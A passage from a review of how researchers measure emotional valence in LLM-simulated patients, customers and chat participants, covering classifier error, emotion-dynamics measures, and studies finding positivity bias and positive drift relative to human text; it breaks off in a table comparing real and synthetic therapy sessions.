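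Other classifiers output emotions such as joy or anger, which researchers then convert to positive or negative. Öhman and Mohammad tested this step on tweets with separate human ratings of valence. On clearly positive or negative tweets, a fixed conversion table was wrong only 3.5% of the time. Among these tweets, 9.0% had both positive and negative emotion labels, such as joy and sadness, but they accounted for 54.8% of the errors of a model that averaged the labels. The label "surprise" barely predicted valence. Öhman and Mohammad recommend keeping a separate "mixed" class or leaving such texts unclassified. Otherwise, the conversion will fail more often on whichever group expresses more mixed feelings.

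### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a language model to label each message. Hoang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, label patients' messages as positive, negative or neutral. They checked it against 20 mental health professionals, who worked in groups of five. The model matched the group's majority label 85% of the time. Some of these matches would happen by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

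κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.73, which implies that about 47% agreement would be expected by chance. The professionals agreed less with one another (0.57 on a related measure), so some of the model's apparent errors are on messages that experts disagree about. The professionals picked specific emotions, which Hoang and colleagues converted to valence, a step that works badly for mixed feelings. Readers cannot tell from a single agreement figure whether the judge errs differently on human and simulated messages.

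Model judges are less reliable when their instructions are vague. Hoang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model's general ratings of simulated patients moved in the opposite direction from experts'. Models may also have the biases they are supposed to detect. GPT-5.1, for instance, overestimated how willing people were to use a service agent again. In the study of depressed patients, gpt-oss-120b simulated some of the patients whose messages it labelled.

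### A worked example of classifier error

Suppose a tool labels 60% of simulated turns and 20% of human turns as positive. It catches 90% of the truly positive turns in both groups. But because the simulated customers are polite, it wrongly flags 30% of their other turns as positive, compared with 5% of the other human turns. If *p* is the true share of positive turns, then

simulated: 0.90*p* + 0.30(1 − *p*) = 0.60, so *p* = 0.50

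human: 0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.20, so *p* ≈ 0.18

The gap falls from 40 points to about 32. Most of the gap in this example is real, but politeness alone could produce one. If the true share of positive turns were 18% in both groups, the tool would still label 41% of the simulated turns positive, creating an apparent gap of 21 points. If simulated customers grow more polite as a chat goes on, the same error can look like positive drift.

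Even with equal error rates in both groups, the tool would understate the gap between them. If it detected 90% of true cases and wrongly flagged 30% of the others in each group, the measured gap would be 60% of the true gap (0.90 − 0.30).

Correcting the shares requires hand labels for both simulated and real text, and a small sample leaves the corrected shares uncertain. Checking 200 simulated turns that are not positive would estimate the 30% false-positive rate only to within about 6 points. Even if every other rate were known exactly, the corrected simulated share could be anywhere from 44% to 55%, and the gap between simulated and real text could be from 27 to 37 points.

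*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion-detection tools on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social media platform whose users tag each post with their own mood. Word lists, trained classifiers and language models all tended to make more errors on men's posts. If a tool misses 20% of women's emotional posts and 30% of men's, women will seem 14% more emotional (0.80 / 0.70 = 1.14) even when there is no difference. The false difference exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of tool and mood tested. Some of these errors may come from posts that do not express the mood their author tagged, in which case the tool missed what the author felt, not what the post expressed. Still, a human sample with a larger share of men than the simulated sample could look less emotional solely because of these errors.

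### Following one speaker's words

Once the text has scores, a researcher can measure how they change. *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues* (Hipson and Mohammad, 2021) introduced a set of measures for this called Utterance Emotion Dynamics. The researcher takes the speaker's words that appear in the NRC lexicon, in order, and averages their valence over a ten-word window that moves forward one word at a time. The resulting line is called the emotional arc. The band where the arc usually lies is the speaker's home base, and a displacement is a stretch where the arc is outside that band.

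Suppose a passenger's home base runs from 0.45 to 0.55. When the passenger learns that a suitcase is lost, the arc drops below this band, reaches its lowest point of 0.25 four words later, and returns to the band after another ten words. The lowest point is 0.20 below the band.

| Measure | Calculation | Passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the arc | 0.50 |
| Variability | Standard deviation of the arc | 0.08 |
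| Displacement length | Words between leaving and returning | 14 |
| Rise rate | Peak distance ÷ words to the peak | 0.05 |
| Recovery rate | Peak distance ÷ words back to home base | 0.02 |

The original rates measure distance from home base in either direction, so the "rise" here is a fall in valence. A simulated patient who recovers quickly from sadness but slowly from joy could therefore have the same average recovery rate as one who does the opposite. *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) measures displacements above and below home base separately, which is better suited to studying positivity bias.

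Hipson and Mohammad found an average displacement length of 9.13 lexicon words, or roughly three turns of dialogue, for 2,687 main characters in films. Part of this length may come from the method, since each word stays in the moving average for ten steps. Their printed formula for home base on a single dimension is the mean ± *t* × σ/√*N*, where σ is the standard deviation, *N* the number of points and *t* about 1. This band is flawed because it describes uncertainty about the mean rather than the range where the arc usually lies, so it narrows as the text gets longer. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and 400 points, it would extend less than 0.01 either side of the mean. Long-winded simulated speakers would then leave home base more easily than terse human ones. Hipson and Mohammad's formula for valence and arousal together does not have this flaw.

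*Feel the Difference?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the five measures to real and synthetic therapy sessions, using a newer version of the lexicon with scores from −1 to +1. The paper describes displacement length as the number of emotion words spoken "more or less than usual". Displacement length was originally defined as how long a speaker stays away from home base, so a longer displacement does not necessarily mean more emotional language.

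### Comparing groups turn by turn

Hoang and colleagues compared whole groups of patients instead of individual arcs. At each turn *i*, they calculated what shares of the simulated messages were negative, neutral and positive (ψᵢ), and did the same for the human messages (*r*ᵢ). They measured the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two, *m*ᵢ = (ψᵢ + *r*ᵢ)/2:

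JSD(ψᵢ ‖ *r*ᵢ) = ½ Σ ψᵢ log₂(ψᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *r*ᵢ log₂(*r*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)

The sums run over the three labels. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the groups have no label in common. The final figure is the average over the first *T* = 16 turns:

*d* = (1/*T*) Σ JSD(ψᵢ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

This average does not show whether a simulation is too positive or too negative. Suppose that at some turn people are 25% negative, 50% neutral and 25% positive. A simulation that is 5% negative, 15% neutral and 80% positive has a divergence of 0.23, and so does one that is 80% negative, 15% neutral and 5% positive. To identify positivity bias, a researcher also has to look at the shares themselves, which Hoang and colleagues plot.

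The divergence also doesn't measure how individual speakers' emotions change from turn to turn. If half the speakers are positive at every turn, the divergence is the same whether the same half stays positive throughout or everyone switches each time. A transition matrix distinguishes these cases.

### Level, volatility and centroid

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, a benchmark by Tan, Xiong and colleagues (AAAI 2026), proposes three measures of how well a model comforts a distressed user. It scores the user's emotion at each turn, *s*ₜ, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The baseline emotional level is the average of these scores over the conversation.

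Their "emotional trajectory volatility" uses a transition matrix, with *m*ᵢⱼ as the entry for the step from state *e*ᵢ to state *e*ⱼ:

volatility = Σ ω(*e*ᵢ) × (*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ) × (*m*ᵢⱼ − *m*ⱼᵢ), over all pairs where *e*ⱼ is more positive than *e*ᵢ

The weight ω is larger for lower states, so improvements from those states count for more. Although its name suggests fluctuation, the measure captures how strongly transitions favor better states over worse ones. A user whose emotions swing widely still scores zero if moves in either direction between any two states are equally likely. With every weight set to 1, the invented matrices from the previous section give −0.05 for people and 1.57 for the simulation. A high value is desirable when evaluating a model meant to comfort users, but in a simulated person it suggests positivity bias.

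The emotional centroid is a pair of numbers, the average emotion before each step (*C*ₓ) and the average after it (*C*ᵧ). Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between them as a sign of consistency across turns. But the two averages cover nearly the same scores, and everything except the first and last cancels:

*C*ᵧ − *C*ₓ = (last score − first score) / number of steps

An average difference of 0.01 per step over 40 steps means a total rise of 0.4, regardless of the values in between. Subtracting the same quantity for real people in matching conversations would give a simple measure of positive drift.

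Tan and colleagues could not do this, because GPT-4o played all their users. If GPT-4o's messages tend to become more positive whatever the reply, part of every comforting model's score comes from that tendency. Their automatic scorer was about 90% accurate in English and 75% in Chinese, but they tested it on existing dialogue collections rather than on GPT-4o's messages. Most models seemed to keep the simulated users happier in English than in Chinese, and the scorer's lower accuracy in Chinese may explain part of that difference.

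### Choosing the people to compare with

The choice of human text can change the result as much as the choice of tool. Suppose simulated customers have an average valence of −0.2. The measured bias is +0.1 if they are compared with crowd workers paid to act out a complaint, who average −0.3, but +0.4 if they are compared with real customers who are angry about losing money, who average −0.6. A political forum might give an even larger gap, but mostly because people go there to argue. The right comparison is with text from the population the simulation is meant to represent.

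Recordings of real clinical sessions are often hard to get. Because of privacy rules, Hoang and colleagues instead used crowd-sourced and acted conversations about depression. Wang and colleagues collected 76 therapy sessions from public sites such as YouTube and Vimeo. They consider these sessions authentic, but people who agree to put their therapy online may be more composed than most clients. If so, comparing synthetic clients with them would understate how much synthetic clients differ from ordinary ones.

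A sound comparison also keeps the situation, persona, length, turn number, partner and instrument the same. Wang and colleagues matched sessions by the client's problem, such as anxiety or low self-esteem, but not by gender or attitude to therapy. Hoang and colleagues matched more closely by writing each simulated patient's profile from a human conversation. They also stopped each simulated conversation after as many patient turns as the human one had, up to a maximum of 16.

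Matching the number of words is harder, because telling a model to be brief may also change its tone. It is safer to leave the messages unchanged and use a score that does not grow with length. Comparing conversations at the same turn number can also mislead. If the angriest customers hang up early, the average valence of those who remain rises even though nobody's mood has improved. Following only conversations of the same length avoids this but excludes the angriest people.

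Emotion can spread between speakers, so the conversation partner matters. Hoang and colleagues had simulated patients talk to a language model playing a counsellor, while the human patients had talked to other people. If the model was more encouraging than those people, it could have made the simulated patients more positive. When they swapped in a different counsellor model, no simulator moved more than two places in their ranking, but they did not test a human counsellor.

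## How much more positive simulated people are than real ones

Simulated people are more positive than real ones in casual chat and customer service, but simulated patients can be more negative than human actors playing the same patients. No single figure describes the gap because the studies use different scales, and two of the most relevant show average valence only in graphs.

### Casual chat

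*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, from October 2025, compares simulated chatrooms with conversations between people. The researchers ran 4,400 chats with eight models: three from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta and two from DeepSeek. Each agent received a topic, such as whether national security requires government surveillance, and a role that either the model or a person had written. The agents took turns in a fixed order, and each wrote two or three sentences or stayed silent.

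The human conversations came from two collections of chats between pairs of paid crowd workers. In PersonaChat, the workers got to know each other while playing characters based on short descriptions. In TopicalChat, they discussed articles and facts they had just read.

The researchers scored every message with VADER, the word-list tool that rates text from −1 to +1. The simulated messages were more positive than the human ones (p < 0.0001). This held for each model against each collection, except that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did not differ from the people in TopicalChat (p = 0.971). DeepSeek's reasoning model was also less positive than the models that do not reason before answering, though still more positive than people.

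The p-values are a poor guide to the size of the gap, because the study compared about 179,000 simulated messages with 320,000 human ones. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the messages count as independent, a difference of 0.005 would be enough for p < 0.0001, and no reader would notice a difference that small. The real gap may be much larger.

The positivity bias measured for o3 also depends on which people it is compared with. The same o3 chats were more positive than PersonaChat and level with TopicalChat, so the crowd workers in TopicalChat must have scored higher than those in PersonaChat. A comparison with TopicalChat alone would have shown no positivity bias in o3.

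Message length may account for part of the gap, since VADER gives longer messages more extreme scores. If the crowd workers wrote less than the agents' two or three sentences, the agents would seem more positive even if both used pleasant words at the same rate. This is a serious possibility because, in the study's other word counts, emotion words made up a larger share of the human messages than of the simulated ones, which is hard to reconcile with the agents being effusive.

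The agents also used fewer words of disagreement and negation in those LIWC counts, which do not grow with message length. Disagreement is not the same as negative valence, since friends can disagree cheerfully, but the lower counts fit the researchers' description of the chats as free of conflict.

The choice of topics probably made a gap harder to find. In each condition, 30 of the 50 topics were debate questions, while the crowd workers mostly chatted about themselves or their reading. People arguing about surveillance are presumably less cheerful than people comparing hobbies, so a comparison with human debates might have shown a larger gap.

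### Larger groups

The researchers also varied the group size from two agents to 32, using only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Above five agents, average valence rose with group size. The researchers suggest that agents in a crowd reinforce one another's politeness and approval.

The rise in valence with group size could also be due to longer chats. Chats with up to five agents stopped at 30 messages, but the limit was 50 for eight agents, 90 for 16 and 150 for 32. Valence and chat length therefore began to rise at the same group size. If agents become more positive as a conversation goes on, longer chats would have a higher average valence whatever the number of participants. Comparing only the first 30 messages of every chat would help separate the two explanations.

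There were also no human groups for comparison. Real groups of 32 might be more or less pleasant than pairs, so showing that the rise is a growing positivity bias would require measuring how people's valence changes with group size.

### Customers with something at stake

Crowd workers have little reason to get upset. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (April 2026) avoids this problem by using records of real customers. Its benchmark, OmniBehavior, contains three months of activity from 200 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people also shop. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were given a user's profile, earlier behaviour and current situation, and predicted what the user did next. In customer service conversations, this meant writing the user's next message.

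Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each message as negative, neutral or positive. Real customers' messages were often negative, while the simulated ones were mostly neutral or positive. The paper describes the real customers' emotions as strongly negative, but the three labels don't measure how strong an emotion is.

Real customers often used terms such as "refund", "fake", "broken" and "hurry up", while the models favoured phrases such as "could you" and "may I ask". Together with the labels, this courtesy suggests that the models understated the customers' anger, though courtesy alone would not show a difference in valence.

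The true gap may be larger. Before the comparison, the researchers removed interactions that a model had flagged as harmful, such as hate speech, and this probably removed some of the angriest messages.

Missing information does not seem to explain all of the models' errors. Three human annotators tried the same prediction task on a sample of cases, and their versions of the customers' messages scored 74.6 out of 100, compared with 57.2 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model. The score covers intent, persona, knowledge and meaning, so it does not show whether the annotators got the emotion right.

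OmniBehavior also shows a gap in engagement. Real users took actions such as clicking, liking or buying on fewer than 10% of the occasions when they could have. Simulators such as Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3 Flash overestimated engagement "by 40-60%", which could be a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. For a user who responds 8% of the time, a 50% overestimate would be a predicted rate of 12% on the first reading and 58% on the second. The paper's "positive interaction rate" measures what people do rather than how they feel, and someone may click on a video because it annoys them.

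The simulated users also resembled one another too much. The researchers measured behaviour with 19 rates, such as how often a user likes or shares something, and divided the typical variation within one user's history by the typical difference between users. The ratio was about 0.29 for real users and between 0.7 and 0.87 for simulated ones, which means that differences between real users were more than three times as large as the variation within one user's history, compared with at most 1.4 times for simulated users. These figures, too, describe actions rather than emotions, but if emotions are equally uniform, a simulation could match the average customer and still leave out the few who are furious.

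Other studies of simulated customers mostly measure how polite or cooperative they are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated turns and 19.9% of human ones. The turns were similar in length, so wordiness doesn't explain the difference. *TRACER* (2026), a study of customer service dialogues, found that excessive cooperativeness was one of the traits that gave away simulated users based on Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao models.

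Models differ in how closely their manner matches that of real people. Zhou and colleagues scored how closely simulated customers matched people in their reactions to an agent's errors, combining emotional expression, accusations and changes of approach. Different groups of people matched one another at 93.5 out of 100. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 87.6 and Qwen3-235B only 56.3. The score does not show whether a mismatched customer is too calm or too angry. GPT-5.1's overall rating of the service was too high by 18% of the scale, so a model can react to errors much as people do and still rate the service too highly.

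*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (November 2026) finds a similar spread. A model writes the user's next message in real conversations with AI assistants, and the study compares it with what the user actually wrote. It measures how much more often users push back when the assistant challenges their position than when it endorses that position. The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its pushback far less than real users did and tended to restate its request. Another GPT model and two Claude models came closer to real users.

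### Replies to posts and continuations of them

In *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign of the bias. They had ChatGPT write 800 tweets about 20 invented events, such as the first flight of a commercial flying car. Each tweet expressed one of seven emotions or none. Three models, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Vicuna and Alpaca, then replied to the tweets as readers.

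The replies to negative tweets were more positive than the tweets, especially when the tweets expressed disgust or anger. They still followed the emotion of the tweets to some extent, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45. But Bian and colleagues had no human replies for comparison, and the EmotionLines dialogues showed that people don't usually match an angry speaker's anger either. A reply can therefore be more positive than the tweet it answers without being more positive than a person's reply would be.

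*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku on two tasks, using real posts about climate change (12,200 from Twitter and 10,900 from Reddit). For replies, the researchers sent each post to the model without instructions, so the model answered as an assistant rather than as another member of the forum. For continuations, they told the model to assume it was the post's author and expand the text, which is much closer to playing a person.

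A classifier assigned each text one of seven labels: joy, surprise, neutral, anger, disgust, fear or sadness. The table shows how often the label stayed the same from a Reddit post to Gemma's continuation of it, and from one line to the same speaker's next line in EmotionLines.

| Emotion | Gemma 2 continuing a post | Same speaker in EmotionLines |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Joy | 0.10 | 0.32 |
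| Anger | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Sadness | 0.13 | 0.26 |

The two columns come from different kinds of text and different labelling methods, so small differences mean little. But Gemma kept anger about as often as the human speakers did, and joy only a third as often. A general positivity bias would produce the opposite pattern. Gemma also turned many non-angry posts into angry ones, while Claude and Llama 3.3 leaned more toward neutral.

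Xu and colleagues conclude that the models weaken both positive and negative emotions, which is the flattening described earlier. But their evidence on positive emotion has problems. They report a consistent loss of "optimism", which is not one of the classifier's labels. Their table of intensity differences also gives the same eight results for joy on Reddit and anger on Twitter, and other rows are repeated in the same way, so some rows are probably mislabeled. The figures for Gemma above come from a separate analysis.

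The study also compares each continuation with the post it extends, because it has no human continuations to compare it with. Someone who opens with an angry sentence may well go on to explain the facts calmly, so human continuations would show how much of the shift toward neutral is a fault of the models.

### Patients who sound worse than actors

The clearest contrary result comes from medical training. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with human actors who had played patients with respiratory complaints, using 21 recorded interviews that contained 1,095 pairs of clinician and patient turns. Each model received a description of the patient's symptoms and history, then answered the clinician's original lines one at a time. Because the models and the actors responded to the same lines, a more encouraging clinician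 can't explain the difference between them.

They used the same emotion classifier as the climate study. Adding the reported average differences to the actors' figures gives these shares:

| Emotion | Human actors | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.3% | 51.0% |
| Disgust | 13.5% | 20.4% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 13.8% |
| Fear | 2.6% | 9.5% |

Disgust, sadness and fear together rose from 24.6% of real answers to 43.7% of simulated ones. The paper does not report joy separately, but the remaining labels (joy, surprise and anger) cover only about 5% of the simulated answers. Even if all of those were joyful, they could not offset the 19-point rise in negative emotion. By this measure, the simulated patients were more negative than the real ones.

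The researchers call the overall difference in emotions small, with a Cramér's V of 0.13 to 0.14, where 0 means identical distributions. The difference varied by model. The share of neutral answers differed from the actors' by 10.7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18.3 for GPT-5.2 and 27.8 for Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model.

Answer length cannot be the main explanation for the gap in neutral answers. Longer answers might look more emotional because they mention more symptoms, and Mixtral averaged 89.7 words per turn, compared with 12.9 for the actors. But GPT-4o averaged only 11.8 words, and its share of neutral answers was still 22 points below the actors' share. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 36 words per turn, and its share differed from the actors' by only 13 points.

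The classifier is a more serious concern. It was trained largely on social media posts and television dialogue, so it may label a factual answer about phlegm as disgust, and one of the patient descriptions includes a cough that brings up green "gunk". That could explain why even the actors seemed disgusted so often. If the models described symptoms more vividly than the actors did, they would receive more negative labels without expressing more distress. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not check the labels against people's judgements.

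The actors may also have been calmer than real patients, since they were not short of breath or waiting for a diagnosis. Frightened patients might express fear in more than 2.6% of their answers. The models were more negative than these actors, which matters if the aim is to replace actors in training, but they may not have been more negative than real patients.

### The culture of the simulated person

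A model's bias can change with the persona's nationality. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six models a survey that 598 European Americans and Latin Americans had already taken. The survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 6, how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. The models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, answered 190 times as each of three personas, an American, a Mexican and a Chilean.

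The survey distinguishes engaging emotions, which connect people (friendliness and guilt, for example), from disengaging ones, which assert the individual (pride and anger, for example). The Latin Americans rated engaging emotions higher, and the European Americans rated disengaging ones higher. All six models rated engaging emotions higher for both groups, which contradicted the European Americans' own ratings.

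To measure valence, the researchers subtracted the average rating of negative engaging emotions, such as guilt, from that of positive ones, such as friendliness. The difference was larger in every model than in people. Among people, Latin Americans had the larger difference, but in every model except Microsoft's Phi 4, the American persona did. Models trained on a lot of American text therefore exaggerated the friendliness of Americans in particular.

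One of the paper's tables lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, the reverse of its text. The table is probably mislabeled, because the researchers reproduced the original survey's findings with their own method.

The models also used less of the scale than people did. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of answers:

*N* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers at point *i*. If everyone chooses 5, *N* is 1, and if the answers are spread evenly over all six points, *N* is 6. For the American persona, the models averaged 2.79, compared with 4.94 for people. The Mexican and Chilean personas averaged 3.30 and 3.23, compared with 5.26 for people from each country.

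Some of the errors depended on how the researchers asked. The Mexican and Chilean personas normally answered in Spanish, and switching to English brought all six models closer to the human pattern overall. Making the models choose between two emotions corrected their portrayal of Americans only in Gemini. Higher temperature settings, which make a model's choice of words more random, brought no consistent improvement.

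These are ratings of what a person would express, and a model that gives friendliness high ratings may not write friendly messages. But the study shows that a bias measured with American personas may not apply to Mexican ones, even for the same model and situation.

### Why the results point in different directions

Both the chatroom study and the patient study tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. All three models were more positive than the crowd workers but expressed more disgust, sadness and fear than the actors. Since the same models produced both results, something about the two settings must have caused the reversal, and differences between models cannot be the whole explanation.

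The choice of instrument doesn't fully explain the differences between studies either. The climate and patient studies used the same classifier, yet the models shifted toward neutral when they continued posts and away from it when they played patients. Still, mentions of symptoms may mislead a classifier in clinical conversations, and long messages may inflate VADER scores in chatroom conversations.

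The assigned role is a more promising explanation. A patient description is full of unpleasant facts, and the models in the patient study also received a running summary of the patient's state that included emotional characteristics. A chatroom agent received a topic and a role, with nothing upsetting in either. A model told about a worsening cough can be expected to write more negative text than one told to chat. A model playing a patient can still have a positivity bias if real patients express more distress than the model does.

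The reference group matters just as much, because the same flattening of emotion can appear as a positivity bias in one study and a negativity bias in another. Suppose a model playing people with problems moves every emotion halfway toward a valence of −0.4. In a study of furious customers at −0.8, the simulated customers would come out at −0.6, which is 0.2 too positive, while in a study of composed actors at −0.2, the simulated actors would come out at −0.3, which is 0.1 too negative.

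These numbers are invented, and the explanation remains a conjecture. It would explain the chatrooms, where people were already pleasant and most models were even more so, only if the valence a model moves toward depends on the situation. None of these studies varied the assigned role and the human reference separately, so they cannot show how much each contributes. An experiment could test the explanation by having one model play both calm and frightened patients and comparing each with recordings of real patients of the same kind.

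OmniBehavior's customer data is the strongest evidence of a positivity bias in this group of studies, because the customers had real problems and the models had to write the customers' next messages. But the customers all came from one Chinese platform, and the published labels do not show the size of the gap between real and simulated customers.

Newer models have since replaced all the models in these comparisons, including the most recent, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The low positivity of o3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model suggests that the gap in casual chat may shrink as more models reason before they answer. But those two models also differ from the others in their training, so the comparison does not show that reasoning is the cause.

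## How simulated conversations move towards positive emotion

A conversation's average valence does not show when the extra positivity appeared, so researchers need valence scores from both early and late turns to detect positive drift. They also need these scores for real people in the same situation as the simulated people. Most studies have only some of this data.

### A neutral post and its 31 replies

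In *Emotion Diffusion in Real and Simulated Social Graphs*, Qiang (2025) simulated a small social network in which a language model wrote the users' messages. One user posted a neutral message, and the model was told to keep a neutral tone in its 31 replies. A sentiment classifier labelled 26 of them (84%) positive and five neutral. "Virtually all" of the replies to those replies were positive, though Qiang gives no count.

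With 31 replies, the 95% confidence interval for the positive share is about 67% to 93%, so even the low end is a clear majority. But the interval accounts only for chance variation among replies to this one post. The share might be quite different for another post, topic or model, and the result comes from a single study.

Qiang also had no human replies to the same post for comparison. People often answer neutral news with thanks or good wishes, and an opening such as "Thanks for posting this" can make a factual reply score as positive on a word-list tool like VADER, which Qiang names as one possible classifier. The 84% therefore shows how often the replies broke the instruction, but not how they compare with what people would write.

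The second round does not require the pull towards positive emotion to have grown stronger. Suppose positive messages always get positive replies, and neutral messages still get them 84% of the time. The positive share in the second round is then

0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.97.

A constant tendency produces a rising share simply because it acts again at each step.

### Why drift and monotony can both be true

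Qiang's second simulation seems to be evidence against a move towards positive emotion. DeepSeek's chat model wrote 100 short chains in which one user posted and three others each replied to the message before. This time the prompts set an emotion, and the chains mostly kept the tone they started with. Qiang contrasts them with discussions among about 9,000 users of Reddit's world news forum, where the tone often shifted as people disagreed or escalated.

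Drift is an overall shift in a conversation's emotion, while monotony is a lack of change from one turn to the next. A ten-turn conversation that goes from neutral to positive on the second turn and stays there has drifted, but it is also monotonous because it changes state only once in nine steps. A thread that keeps switching between anger and neutral changes at every step but has no overall drift. The simulated speakers in the earlier example with two transition matrices showed both faults, since they moved quickly into the positive state and then seldom left it.

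The prompts probably account for much of the difference between Qiang's two simulations. The model followed an instruction to express an emotion better than an instruction to express none, plausibly because "be angry" specifies what to write, whereas "stay neutral" still allows a chat model's usual friendliness. This also means that the chains stayed constant partly because the model was following its instructions. Qiang also suspects that the prompts fixed the tone.

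We can learn even less about language models from the shape of the simulated network, because the study's design determined it. The simulation consisted of 100 separate chains of four new users, so it had 400 users and 300 replies, no user appeared twice, and nobody came back to answer a reply. Real people following the same design would have produced the same network, although Qiang treats its simplicity as a limitation of simulations with language models.

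The Reddit comparison is also limited, because Qiang describes the shifts in tone without giving transition rates. Some of these shifts may be labelling errors. According to the paper, the labelling came after a cleaning step that removed common English words using a standard list, which includes "not". If the classifier read the cleaned text, "not good" became "good". Random errors like this make a thread look more changeable than it is. People arguing about world news probably do change tone more often than chains with a set emotion, but the size of the difference is unknown.

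An older simulator seems to do better. *S3* (2023) describes a simulated social network that starts from real users' data, and reports that it reproduced how emotion spread online during a Chinese scandal about a mother of eight, including separate peaks. But the comparison concerns how much emotion the messages contained over time, so a simulation could match the timing of the peaks and still get the valence wrong.

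### Depressed patients who improve within a few turns

Simulated patients provide stronger evidence of drift, because researchers have compared them with human speakers turn by turn. In April 2026, Hoang and colleagues tested seven models as simulated patients with depression, including GPT-4.1 mini and several Llama and Qwen models. They set up each model as a patient in two ways, which gave 14 simulators.

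A language model sorted the patients' messages into stages that psychotherapy researchers use. In the "problem" stage, patients are stuck and describe their distress without much reflection. In "transition" they begin to examine it, and in "change" they show new understanding, hope or a plan. Messages without therapeutic content counted as filler. The simulated patients moved out of the problem stage by about the third turn. More than 40% of the human patients' messages were still in the problem stage throughout the first 16 turns.

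Valence followed a similar course. With every simulator, the simulated patients began mostly negative, and by the fourth turn their positive messages were increasing rapidly. Human patients were more mixed from the start. Their negative messages never dominated and became less common only gradually, while positive ones rose a little and then fell back. At any turn, 30 to 50% of the human patients were neutral, whereas the simulated patients were hardly ever neutral after their first message.

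So the simulated patients were too negative at first and too positive later, and these errors could cancel out in an average over the whole conversation. As an invented example, suppose simulated patients' valence averages −0.6 in the first half and +0.3 in the second, while human patients' valence averages −0.2 and −0.1. Both groups average −0.15 overall, so the positivity bias is zero. But valence rises by 0.9 for the simulated patients and by only 0.1 for the human patients, a positive drift of 0.8.

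The results for stage and valence overlap. The instructions for labelling stages list negative emotions under "problem" and hope under "change", and the same model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned both sets of labels. A patient whose tone becomes more positive will therefore also tend to count as making progress.

The simulated patients' messages were also several times as long as the human patients', which complicates the comparison further. After three turns, a simulated patient has written roughly 190 to 960 words, which would take a human patient 11 to 53 messages. The simulated patients may therefore not improve unusually fast if progress is measured by words instead of turns. Turns matter more for a trainee counsellor, though, because a patient who recovers after three exchanges gives the trainee only three chances to respond to someone who is stuck.

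Of the 1,398 human conversations used for comparison, 923 are chats between crowd workers, one seeking help and the other giving it. The rest are transcripts of counselling sessions and motivational interviews. This mixture could distort the comparison in either direction. Crowd workers with milder troubles may sound more neutral than patients in a clinic, which would make the simulated patients' gloomy openings look more exaggerated than they are. Actors who demonstrate a successful session may improve faster than real patients, which would make the simulated patients' improvement look less rushed than it is.

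The simulated therapist, gpt-oss-20b, may also have caused part of the drift if it kept steering towards solutions. Hoang and colleagues got consistent findings with a second counsellor model, which its developers had trained on comparisons aligned with psychotherapists' preferences. This makes it unlikely that the drift came from something peculiar to one model, but both models may tend to encourage clients in a way that human counsellors don't.

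The way the patient is set up also affects the course of valence. One method gives the model a structured account of the patient's beliefs, thoughts and emotions. The other makes the model check its replies against expert-written principles. With all seven models, the first method brought the course of valence closer to that of the human patients. A small Llama model with eight billion parameters matched them best, scoring 80.8 out of 100, and the poorest match scored 61.8. These scores exclude neutral messages, so they do not reflect the simulators' lack of neutral replies.

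The 20 mental health professionals who checked the valence labels also checked the overall ranking of the simulators. They read excerpts from two simulated conversations about the same patient, with a human conversation for reference, and chose the more realistic simulation. Their majority choice agreed with the ranking 92% of the time (kappa 0.82). The pairs were fairly easy to rank because the two simulators were always at least four places apart.

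More importantly for drift, each excerpt contained only the first three patient messages, so the professionals could not see whether a patient became positive too early later on. Their agreement therefore supports the ranking more than the finding about valence. Some of their comments are relevant to valence, though. They noted that the less realistic patients reflected on themselves too much and proposed coping strategies too soon, when real patients might still feel overwhelmed.

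### Therapy sessions, speaker by speaker

Wang and colleagues compared real and synthetic therapy sessions in August 2025, with less clear results. All the sessions used cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps clients recognise and change unhelpful thoughts, and the synthetic ones came from the CACTUS collection. Of the 76 real sessions, the researchers used the 58 about anxiety, self-esteem or relationships. They compared these with 58 synthetic sessions covering the same mix of problems, and did this ten times with a different synthetic set each time.

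The averages differ between the two speakers (valence and arousal run from −1 to +1).

| Measure | Real client | Synthetic client | Real counsellor | Synthetic counsellor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean valence | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.230 | 0.307 |
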